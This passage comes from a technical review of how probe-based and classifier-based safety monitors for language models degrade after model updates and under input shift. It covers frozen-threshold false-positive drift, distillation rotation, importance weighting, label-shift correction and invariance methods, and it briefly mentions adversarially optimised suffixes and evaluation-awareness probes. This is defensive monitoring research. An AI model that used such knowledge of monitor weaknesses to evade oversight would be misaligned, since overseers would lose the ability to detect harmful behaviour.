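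A uniform shift is also a simplification, since an update can stretch or compress the scores. If the standard deviation in the worked example grew by 20% on top of the shift, 13.5% of benign prompts would reach the threshold. Shire and Kim tested how well these two changes explain the false-positive rate after an update. They shifted and rescaled the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then compared the resulting false-positive rate with the real one. Across 63 Phase 2 cells, which include other layers, the calculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate in 90% of cells. Without the rescaling, it was that close in 73%. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it can explain the new rate but not predict it.

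The failure also occurred when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. The network failed closed in seven of the nine Phase 1 cells, with similar increases in false alarms.

To see whether the content of an update matters, Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters on one base model, Mistral 7B, keeping the rank, learning rate and number of steps equal. After training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the false-positive rate stayed within 1.6 times its target even at the worst layer. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 10 to 21 times the target at the worst layer. A second safety dataset had a similar effect, although some of its conversations contained test prompts. Training for 25 steps moved the rate further than training for 100 or 400 did. They trained each adapter only once, so the exact ratios could change with another seed, but the difference between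 general and safety training is large. Safety training moved the benign prompts slightly towards the harmful side of the probe, which may explain the higher false-positive rate.

### Distilled models and stages of post-training

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) tests whether a probe still works after a heavier change to the model, distillation. Here, distillation means fine-tuning a base model on 800,000 training samples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest for four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each one unchanged to the distilled version of its base model and to the developer's own chat version.

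AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, whose prompts were not used in training. There was no sign of a general loss, but the experiment was small, with 450 XSTest prompts, and the margins of error for the distilled models allow a loss of up to about 0.045 in one family.

Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If both classes form round clouds of equal size, a frozen probe captures cos θ of the distance between them after a rotation by an angle θ. For the distilled Llama model, θ was 35 degrees, so the frozen probe would capture 82% of the distance. A probe trained on that model reached an AUROC of 0.930, and the formula predicts about 0.89 for the frozen one. Tsatsos measured 0.897 for the frozen probe, compared with 0.908 on the base model. The AUROC scale is compressed near the top,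 so even a fairly large rotation lowers AUROC by only a few points. In addition, the probe's score depends only on movement along its own weights, and part of the rotation was probably in other directions.

False alarms increased. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Nobody had tuned that threshold to a target rate, but the result fits the pattern in which the ranking stays stable while the appropriate threshold shifts.

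Shire and Kim report that Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, a study of privacy guardrails, trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B, found them less accurate at most layers of its instruct version, and advised retraining after every fine-tune. Shire and Kim tested a harmfulness probe on the same update and found that AUROC rose slightly while false positives grew by a factor of 1.6. These findings can both be right, because accuracy depends on a threshold and can fall when scores merely shift. The difference in concept may also matter, since privacy was the most fragile concept in Duan's benchmark.

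Several 2026 studies follow probes through post-training one stage at a time. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. Most of the change comes with the supervised stage:

- *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across OLMo's stages, for probes that detect whether a model recognises a prompt as a test. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and the final reasoning stage are almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998, or under four degrees apart. The base model's direction is 44 degrees away in the 7B model and 34 degrees in the 32B model.
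- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) finds the same timing in OLMo 2 7B, where probe accuracy jumped from 0.787 to 0.953 at the supervised stage and then levelled off.
- *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim summarise, carries frozen probes through the stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes had appeared after the supervised stage.
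- *The Base Case*, another anonymous submission in their summary, holds a threshold set for 5% false positives across the checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and Apertus 8B. The ranking survived and the threshold drifted, and it drifted less when the update started from a model that had already had post-training.

The table of Shire and Kim's cells shows the same break for OLMo 2, with false positives rising almost sixfold at the supervised stage and by 5% at the next. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that activations after reinforcement learning were nearly identical to the base model's, with cosines of 0.9998 or higher, and that AUROC moved by at most 0.002. Those checkpoints had barely changed, so the result is weak evidence about heavier reinforcement learning.

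### Why the estimates of damage differ

It is odd that small adapters did more harm to the ranking in one benchmark than complete post-training did in two other studies. Their designs differ in nearly every respect:

| | Duan | Shire and Kim | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Quantisation, LoRA, QLoRA | Public releases and post-training stages | Distillation, instruction tuning |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt | Average over the prompt | Average over the last eight tokens |
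| Layer | Six fixed layers, all counted | The best before the update | The best on the training prompts |
| Training prompts per probe | At most 595 | 3,200 | At most 400 on XSTest |
| Regularisation | Strength not stated | Tuned, fairly strong | Library default |
| Change in AUROC | Median −0.037 to −0.057 after fine-tuning | −0.006 to +0.005 | −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest |

The type of update explains less of the change in AUROC than one would expect. Shire and Kim's own LoRA adapters had the same rank as Duan's, 16, but the median change was about −0.009 for theirs and −0.037 for Duan's. Shire and Kim call this difference unexplained because the model, data, task and amount of training all differed between the two.

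The privacy results show that the probe's concept matters, but it does not explain this disagreement. Harmfulness probes had large drops in at least half of Duan's fine-tuned cells. Shire and Kim also studied harmfulness, and their Phase 2 prompts came from WildGuardMix, as Duan's did. No concept is safe in every setting, either. Duan's refusal probes used XSTest and their performance barely changed, yet Shire and Kim cite average losses of 5.1 to 9.7 points on XSTest from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, where the updates were small fine-tunes that trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse.

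Choosing the best layer does make a probe look more robust, because AUROC falls further at other layers. But across all the layers Shire and Kim tested in Phase 1, only two of 156 cells met Duan's criteria for a large drop or an operational failure, so layer choice alone can't explain a rate of 43%.

Token position is a better candidate. A model prepares its answer at the last token of a chat prompt, and post-training is meant to change answers. In *Represented but misread*, probes trained on the base model and applied to the final checkpoint lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of class separation on the tokens of the text itself, at any depth, averaged over models. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.90, that is a drop of about 0.02.

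Shire and Kim provide a more direct comparison for OLMo 2's supervised stage. AUROC rose by 0.003 with activations averaged over the message, but fell by 0.048, almost a large drop, at the last position. They chose the layer and the regularisation anew for that test, so position was not the only thing that changed, but a five-point difference on one update is hard to ignore. Duan's check on the model's responses also suggests that position matters. In twelve cells, probes on the response lost 0.082 and probes on the prompt lost 0.030. Position is therefore the most plausible main cause, though no one has yet applied both ways of reading to the same set of adapters with everything else equal.

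Regularisation probably matters less. The library's weak default penalty increased Shire and Kim's worst loss, but Tsatsos used the same default with far fewer training prompts and found hardly any loss, so a weak penalty does not by itself make a probe fragile.

Some of the disagreement comes only from the choice of metric. AUROC doesn't measure damage to the operating point, which is larger in relative terms at stricter thresholds. In the worked example, the one-standard-deviation shift multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by nine but a 5% rate only by five. When Shire and Kim repeated their test with a 5% target, six cells failed instead of eleven. AUROC can also understate a loss of ranking at the low false-positive rates that matter most. Duan's harmfulness probes lost a median 0.024 of AUROC, but 10 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

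That last figure uses the same false-positive rate before and after the update, and Duan does not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold. The benchmark therefore does not show whether the quantised probes, whose ranking hardly changed, also kept their false-positive rate. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold after pruning, which compresses a model by deleting weights.

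## Does domain adaptation help when the inputs change?

Researchers developed domain adaptation for input shift, where the operator has labels for the source texts but not for the target texts. On text, these methods have seldom beaten standard training, which ignores the target texts. Several of the best-known methods make a classifier worse when the share of harmful texts also changes. In a comparison across 560 shifts, a simple correction for the new class proportions did best on text, but only one of the datasets was text.

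### Reweighting the source texts

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift. The operator wants a low average loss under the target distribution q but has labels only under the source distribution p. Because covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, weighting each source text turns one average into the other:

E_q[loss(x, y)] = E_p[r(x) × loss(x, y)], with r(x) = q(x)/p(x).

Suppose 90% of the source texts are short and 10% are long, while the target texts are split evenly. Each short text gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each long one 0.5/0.1 = 5. The developer multiplies every text's loss by its weight and otherwise trains as usual.

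Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, (Σr)²/Σr², which is roughly the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally precise estimate. In this example, 1,000 source texts have an effective sample size of only 360. If some kind of text never occurs in the source, p(x) is zero for that kind, and no weighting can make up for its absence.

Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for real texts, so developers usually estimate the ratio with a second classifier that learns to tell source embeddings from target embeddings. If it gives a text a probability d(x) of coming from the target, then

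r(x) = d(x)/(1 − d(x)) × (number of source texts)/(number of target texts).

This works only while the source and target sets overlap. If the second classifier separates them perfectly, d(x) is near zero for every source text, and the weights no longer show which source texts resemble the target.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found this failure in three of four safety classifiers. Leong used the weights for conformal prediction rather than for training. A conformal method gives each prompt a set of labels, which may contain "benign", "harmful", both or neither. It includes a label if the classifier's uncertainty about it is below a cut-off. The method chooses the cut-off so that the set contains the true label for a target share of prompts, here 90%. Coverage is the share actually achieved.

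Leong set the cut-off using 300 benign prompts, estimated the weights with logistic regression on embeddings, and clipped them to between 0.1 and 10. For Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and a model called Text-Moderation, the logistic regression separated source from target perfectly, so every weight fell to 0.1. Equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights, and the output gave no warning of the problem. Only a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller model than Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, kept useful weights. Its coverage on paraphrased harmful prompts rose from 0.395 to 0.785. On prompts with suffixes optimised to fool it, 93% of its weights also fell to 0.1 and coverage barely changed.

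Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a linear classifier can generally separate a few hundred points perfectly, however they are grouped. As a check, Leong split unshifted prompts at random into two groups and trained the same logistic regression on Text-Moderation's embeddings to tell them apart. It was 94% accurate on its training prompts, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to chance. At least for this classifier, overfitting explains part of the collapse.

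Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions of greatest variance partly repaired the weights. On a shift that Leong calls temporal, coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, both models' weights collapsed again. ShieldGemma's starting figure of 0.690 matches its coverage without any weights. Its gain is smaller when measured from the collapsed weights, which already gave coverage of about 0.765, partly because of a quirk in the formula.

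This is weak evidence that reweighting helps a safety classifier in use. The "temporal" shift is a run of benign prompts followed by public jailbreak prompts, with no dates attached. All the calibration prompts were benign and all the shifted ones harmful, so the class proportions changed completely, which importance weighting is not designed to handle. The repair was also not tested on the other shifts.

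Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. When the calibration data contains only benign prompts, reweighting can raise coverage of harmful prompts only by raising the cut-off, which lets more labels into every prediction set. A set with both labels always counts as correct but doesn't show whether the prompt is harmful, and Leong did not measure how often such sets occurred.

### Correcting for new class proportions

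Under label shift, the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same on the target, so the operator can use them to estimate the share of target texts that are positive from the share the classifier flags. Lipton and colleagues showed in 2018 how to do this with a confusion matrix, which tabulates predictions against true labels.

Let C_ij be the share of source texts with predicted class i and true class j, and μ_i the share of target texts that the classifier assigns to class i. The unknown weights are w_j = q(y=j)/p(y=j). Under label shift, μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ.

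Take a source set that is half harmful, and a classifier that catches 90% of harmful texts and flags 10% of benign ones:

| Share of source texts | Truly benign | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted benign | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Predicted harmful | 0.05 | 0.45 |

On the target, the classifier flags 18% of texts. That gives two equations:

0.45 w_benign + 0.05 w_harmful = 0.82

0.05 w_benign + 0.45 w_harmful = 0.18

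The solution is w_benign = 1.8 and w_harmful = 0.2, so harmful texts make up 0.2 × 50% = 10% of the target. To correct a score, the operator multiplies its odds by 0.2/1.8, or one ninth. This lowers a score of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) to 0.31 (odds of 0.44 to 1). With two classes, the correction never changes the ranking of texts, so it has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold. It also improves calibration.

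The estimate is least reliable when very few texts are harmful, which is usually the case for safety classifiers. Suppose a classifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one prompt in a thousand is harmful. It flags 1.09% of traffic, from which the equations recover the correct share of 0.1%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1.5% on the new traffic, the classifier flags 1.59% and the estimate becomes 0.66%, more than six times the true share. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.8%, the estimate is negative.

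### Making source and target features look alike

Another group of methods changes the features themselves. The aim is to make source and target features statistically indistinguishable, in the hope that a classifier trained on one will then work on the other. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the remaining difference:

- CORAL (correlation alignment) compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The basic version multiplies each centred source vector by C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2), where C_S and C_T are the source and target covariances. The source features then have the target's covariance, and the developer trains the classifier on them. A version for neural networks adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss.
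- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities: MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 × mean k(s, t), for source vectors s and target vectors t. The similarity k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) is near 1 for vectors close together and near 0 for distant ones. With this k, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can register differences that covariances miss.
- DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell source features from target features, while the layers that compute the features learn to defeat it. Those layers minimise the classification loss on source labels minus λ times the discriminator's loss. In practice, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the discriminator's training signal before it reaches them.

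An operator who cannot retrain f can still use these methods by training a small network on top of the frozen vectors.

### Why matched features can still give wrong labels

The usual justification for matching features is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate before showing its limits. Apart from a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it holds for every classifier h in a class H that

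target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ*.

D measures how far apart the domains are by taking the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. λ* is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint classifier, which is the one in H with the lowest such sum. The bound follows because h can be wrong on a target text only if it disagrees with the best joint classifier or if that classifier is wrong. D limits how much more often the two disagree on the target than on the source.

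Training on source labels while matching features across domains lowers the source error and D, the distance between the source and target feature distributions. It may also raise λ*, the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier could reach on those features. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that computing λ* requires target labels, so nobody would notice the increase without them.

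Zhao and colleagues give an example in which matching ruins an easy problem. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 belong to class 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain.

Now suppose the feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so D is zero. But class 1 now lies above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Any label a classifier gives a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1. The map has therefore raised λ* from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target input wrong.

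When class proportions differ, matching the features forces errors even without such a contrived map. Suppose half the source texts and 10% of the target texts are harmful, and the features match perfectly. Any classifier using these features flags the same share of texts in both domains. If it flags 50%, it misclassifies at least 40% of the target texts, and if it flags 10%, it misclassifies at least 40% of the source texts. At any rate in between, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points.

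Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers imperfectly matched features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that learning matched features while minimising source error is "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Safety classifiers trained on evenly split data can come close to the worst case.

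### Self-training and test-time adaptation

In self-training, the classifier labels the target texts and trains on those labels, called pseudo-labels. Developers often keep only the confident ones. This helps if confident predictions are mostly right, but any confident mistakes become training data. FixMatch, a popular version for images, takes a pseudo-label from a slightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to predict it from a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student uses similar alterations but trains one model fully before training a new model on the first one's pseudo-labels. Cropping a photograph or changing its colours leaves the label intact, but comparable alterations for text are less well developed.

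Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on target data without reusing the source data. Many image models contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. BN-adapt replaces these statistics with ones computed from the target data. TENT also adjusts the layers' scale and shift parameters to reduce the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p_k log p_k, which makes the model more confident.

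Most language models have no batch-normalisation layers, because they normalise each token's vector separately. An operator could still do something similar with a probe that standardises its inputs, by recomputing the means and standard deviations on new traffic. This can raise the false-positive rate if the share of harmful texts changes. Suppose benign texts score −1 on average and harmful ones +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 0. If half the texts are harmful, the overall mean is 0 and the false-positive rate is 2.3%. If only 10% of the new texts are harmful, the mean drops to −0.8. Subtracting it moves the average benign score up to −0.2, and the false-positive rate rises to 34%, although the benign texts have not changed.

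### Results under common conditions

The papers that introduced these methods mostly tested them on images, using datasets and tuning that differed from paper to paper. Around 2021, researchers began to rerun the methods side by side.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets with realistic shifts. Two of these are text datasets, Civil Comments and Amazon reviews. On Civil Comments, which Sahoo and colleagues also used, classifiers are scored by their accuracy on the demographic group where they do worst. On Amazon reviews, they predict the star ratings given by new reviewers and are scored by their accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. The table also includes Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital.

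| Accuracy on the shifted test data (%) | Civil Comments | Amazon reviews | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.6 | 54.2 | 82.0 |
| CORAL | – | 53.3 | 77.9 |
| DANN | – | 53.3 | 68.4 |
| Pseudo-labels | 66.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| Noisy Student | – | – | 86.7 |
| Further pre-training on unlabelled data | 65.7 | 53.9 | 91.4 |
| Standard training with true labels for the extra data | 69.4 | 56.4 | – |

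On text, no method clearly beat standard training. Pseudo-labels gained 0.3 points on Civil Comments, which is well within the variation between runs. On the tissue images, Noisy Student and further pre-training helped, while CORAL, DANN and simple pseudo-labels made results worse.

Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings using labelled data from another shifted domain, separate from the test domain, which favoured the methods more than a real operator's tuning would. Faulty code is also unlikely to explain the poor results, because most of the same implementations beat standard training on a familiar image benchmark, where models learn from photographs and then classify sketches.

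But the text datasets left little room for improvement. Even standard training with true labels for the extra texts adds only 2.8 and 2.2 points (last row of the table). Both tests measure performance on subgroups rather than on an entirely new kind of text, so they are weaker evidence about large changes of topic or style. For Civil Comments, the unlabelled comments also did not come from the target data.

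In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) also varied the class proportions. They took 14 datasets of images, text and tables whose inputs already differed between domains, and resampled the target data to make some classes rarer and others more common. They then compared 13 methods with standard training on the resulting 560 pairs of source and target data.

Many of the methods helped when class proportions stayed roughly the same. When the proportions changed most severely, all the popular methods except Noisy Student tended to do worse than standard training. The theory had predicted this for DANN, but the same happened with self-training and test-time adaptation.

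Garg and colleagues then added two corrections to each method. During training, they resampled the source data by label and the target data by pseudo-label so that every class was equally common. After training, they estimated the target's true class proportions, using methods related to the confusion-matrix one, and reweighted the predictions to match. These corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the class proportions changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

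On text, standard training plus the final reweighting worked best overall, without any feature matching or self-training. The reweighting worked even though its central assumption, that p(x|y) stays fixed, did not hold in these tests. However, the benchmark's only text dataset is Civil Comments, which has no class as rare as harmful prompts are in real traffic.

### Choosing settings without target labels

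Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the strength of the matching penalty, λ, or when to stop training. Accuracy on source data is a poor guide to these choices because the goal is to do well on target data, and the operator has no target labels to measure accuracy there.

Many published gains relied on target labels that the methods were supposed to do without. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) reviewed 49 conference papers, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of the 35, the code selected models by their accuracy on labelled target data. Five of the six papers that claimed to use particular label-free checks also did this.

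Musgrave and colleagues reimplemented methods from 20 papers. For each method, they tried 100 settings on each of 19 image tasks and used target labels to choose the best. Even with this advantage, gains were smaller than the literature suggested. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the papers from 2021 reported a lead of 32.5 points over standard training on the most favourable task, while Musgrave and colleagues measured 12.7. Across all twelve OfficeHome tasks, standard training averaged 62.6%, DANN 65.7% and the best method 69.8%.

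Selecting without target labels erased most or all of the gain. Musgrave and colleagues tried several label-free scores on eleven of the tasks. One rewards models whose individual predictions are confident but spread over many classes, and another weights source accuracy towards images that resemble the target. Averaging their published figures over the eleven tasks gives:

| How the model was selected | Average target accuracy |
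|---|---|
| With target labels | 82.6% |
| Confident and varied predictions | 68.7% |
| Weighted source accuracy | 67.5% |
| No adaptation: standard training | 71.5% |

The last row comes from a different split of the target data, so small differences mean little. But using either score to pick both the method and its settings would have done no better, on average, than skipping adaptation. Fixing the method in advance helps somewhat. When DANN's settings were selected with target labels, it gained about 8 points over standard training. Selecting them without labels on the same tasks gave results 5.5 to 11.5 points lower on average, depending on the score.

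*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test beyond images. It compared 20 methods that do not train a deep network, including importance weighting and CORAL, across 51 shifts in images, text, tables and biomedical data. It split the data repeatedly, picked settings using unlabelled target data and one of five label-free scores, and measured accuracy on separate test data. Again, settings picked with these scores gave clearly lower accuracy than settings picked with target labels. The published results may still be slightly optimistic, because for each method the benchmark uses the score that gave the best average accuracy on the targets, which can only be identified with target labels.

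A small labelled sample of target texts would make selection much easier, but Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone with such labels should train on them. For an operator with human reviewers, a few hundred fresh labels may therefore help more than choosing among adaptation methods.

### Frozen features from large models

Most of these benchmarks involved training or fine-tuning the whole network. A probe instead takes frozen vectors as input, and these may already represent source and target texts similarly. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) froze several embedding models and trained a small network on top of each to classify sentiment in about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews. The embedding models included Qwen3-Embedding in three sizes and FinBERT, a smaller model with extra pre-training on financial text.

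Adaptation made no useful difference on one target, the film-review dataset SST-2. For each embedding model tested, scores varied by at most 0.006 across six combinations of methods, and no combination meaningfully beat standard training.

The other target was financial news. Scores there are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes:

| Training on top of frozen features | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
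|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

Tran and colleagues suggest that adaptation helps when the frozen model has learned little about the target domain, as with the smallest Qwen model, and can harm a model that has already learned it well, as DANN harmed FinBERT. This is plausible, but the financial test had only 93 sentences and most results come from a single run. The 8-billion-parameter model also fits the pattern poorly, because it did badly under standard training, yet no method helped it.

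The paper's own results for that model show that the test is unstable. With the same three losses, the model scored 0.428 on the financial sentences in this experiment and 0.944 in a separate one. The main difference was that, in the better run, the small network adapted to film reviews before it adapted to financial news. If the order of training can change the score by half a point on a scale from 0 to 1, differences in score between the losses are weak evidence of which loss is better.

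The gain for the smallest model also needs careful interpretation. The contrastive loss, which pulls together examples with the same label, raised the score from 0.309 to 0.549 using only source labels. Much of the possible improvement therefore required no target data. Tran and colleagues fixed the strength of each loss in advance rather than tuning it on target labels. But an operator without the test labels could not have identified DANN with MMD as the best of the six combinations. The models were also tested on the same 93 sentences that were used, without labels, for matching.

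The low starting score may be due to a poorly placed decision threshold. A classifier that labelled all 93 sentences negative would score about 0.28, close to the smallest model's 0.309. That model's scores may all have shifted to one side of the threshold while still ranking positive sentences above negative ones. Macro F1 cannot distinguish this from a real loss of information, and a new threshold might have produced much of the improvement that the adaptation methods did.

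## Does regularising the representation in training help?

Domain adaptation needs texts from the target domain. Representation regularisation needs only source data, although the classifier must then work on domains it has never met. Its methods have two different aims. Invariance penalties push a network towards features that predict the label equally well in every training domain. Feature-preserving methods keep fine-tuning from damaging what a model learned in pretraining. (Tying a new version of a model to its predecessor is a separate use of regularisation, which a later section covers.)

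On standard image benchmarks, invariance penalties have mostly failed to improve accuracy, while averaging a network's weights has raised it by about three percentage points. Defenders of the penalties object, with some justification, that these benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift.

### Penalising features that predict unevenly

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can score well by classifying the background, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. A toxicity classifier can learn a similar shortcut if comments that name a minority group are often toxic in its training data. Researchers call such a correlation spurious when it may not hold in other data.

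Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset from the same paper, reduces the problem to two features. Each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green. The label records whether the digit is 5 or higher, but a random 25% of labels are flipped, so a classifier that goes by shape alone is right 75% of the time. Colour is a better guide than shape in both training domains and a terrible one in the test domain:

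| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Ideal weight on shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ideal weight on colour | 1.39 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

The ideal weight for a feature that agrees with the label with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Standard training pools the two training domains, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so colour gets a weight of 1.73. Shape gets 1.10, so the classifier follows colour whenever the two conflict. It classifies 85% of the training images correctly and 10% of the test images.

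Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) exploits the fact that the ideal weight on colour differs between the training domains. It looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every domain at once. The practical version minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Φ(x) is the network's score for an input x, R_e is the average loss in training domain e, and w is a dummy multiplier. The derivative is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that domain. A rule that gives colour a weight of 1.73 and ignores shape is overconfident in domain 1 and underconfident in domain 2, so its derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087. A rule that uses only shape, with a weight of 1.10, has a derivative of zero in both. But the colour rule has the lower average loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so λ must be about 20 before the shape rule beats every rule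 based on colour alone.

V-REx (risk extrapolation) has a simpler penalty, the variance of the losses across domains:

average of R_e + β × variance of R_e.

In the example, the colour rule has a loss of 0.51 in domain 1 and 0.34 in domain 2, while the shape rule has a loss of 0.56 in both, so a large enough β favours the shape rule. The drawback is that domains can differ in difficulty. If annotators were more careless in one domain, even the shape rule would have unequal losses, and V-REx would penalise it.

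Both methods need to know which domain each training example came from. For a moderation classifier, the domains might be platforms, languages or months.

### How many training domains does IRM need?

Two domains are enough in the example because it has only one spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse what happens with more spurious features. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while d others have a relation that changes between domains. The observed inputs mix both kinds, and the developer has unlimited data from each of E training domains.

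If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the classifier that uses only stable features when there are more than d domains. With d or fewer, some classifier that relies on unstable features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it.

For example, suppose swear words are a strong sign of toxicity on site A and a weak one on site B, and capital letters are the reverse. Neither feature is stable, but their sum may predict toxicity equally well on both sites, in which case IRM's constraint does not exclude it. The sum would be useless on a third site where neither feature predicts toxicity. Each training domain adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and d unstable features provide d weights for satisfying these equations.

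This is a serious limitation for a linear head on frozen embeddings, because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, many of which may carry unstable features, and a developer rarely has more than a handful of distinct domains. The guarantee given by Arjovsky and colleagues also requires more domains as the problem grows, but in their experiments two were often enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear networks is worse. They construct a network that uses only stable features on nearly all the training data but uses all features on inputs far from it. Its IRM penalty is close to zero because almost no training examples fall in the region where it uses unstable features. On a sufficiently different domain, it behaves like a classifier trained in the standard way, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the unstable correlations reverse there. Similar constructions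 show the same failure for V-REx and other alternatives to IRM.

The theorem proves that such a network exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Still, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that training produced similar networks in practice. On Colored MNIST, most of the methods it tested failed because their features became invariant only on the training domains.

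### Keeping the pretrained features

Feature-preserving methods aim to keep the features that a large pretrained model learned from far more kinds of input than the developer's training set contains. Fine-tuning on a narrow source dataset can overwrite useful ones.

**Training the head first (LP-FT).** LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) trains a new head on its own before fine-tuning the whole model. Without that first step, the head starts with arbitrary weights, so its early errors are large, and fine-tuning changes the features to compensate. For example, suppose a pretrained model computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a head multiplies the result by v. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, so v = 1 is correct with these features. If v starts at 0 and x₂ is 0 in all the training data, fine-tuning in small steps on the squared error raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1,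 at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Because b₂ stays at 1, the model then outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. With LP-FT, v reaches 1 before fine-tuning starts, so no error remains and fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged.

**Averaging before and after (WiSE-FT).** WiSE-FT combines a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning as (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after, with α between 0 and 1. The aim is to keep most of the accuracy gained on the source data and most of the original model's accuracy on other kinds of data. The original model must be able to do the task without fine-tuning. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. For a linear head on frozen features, averaging the weights gives the same average of the two models' scores. This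 isn't guaranteed for a deep network, where the method works only if the loss stays low along the line between the two sets of weights.

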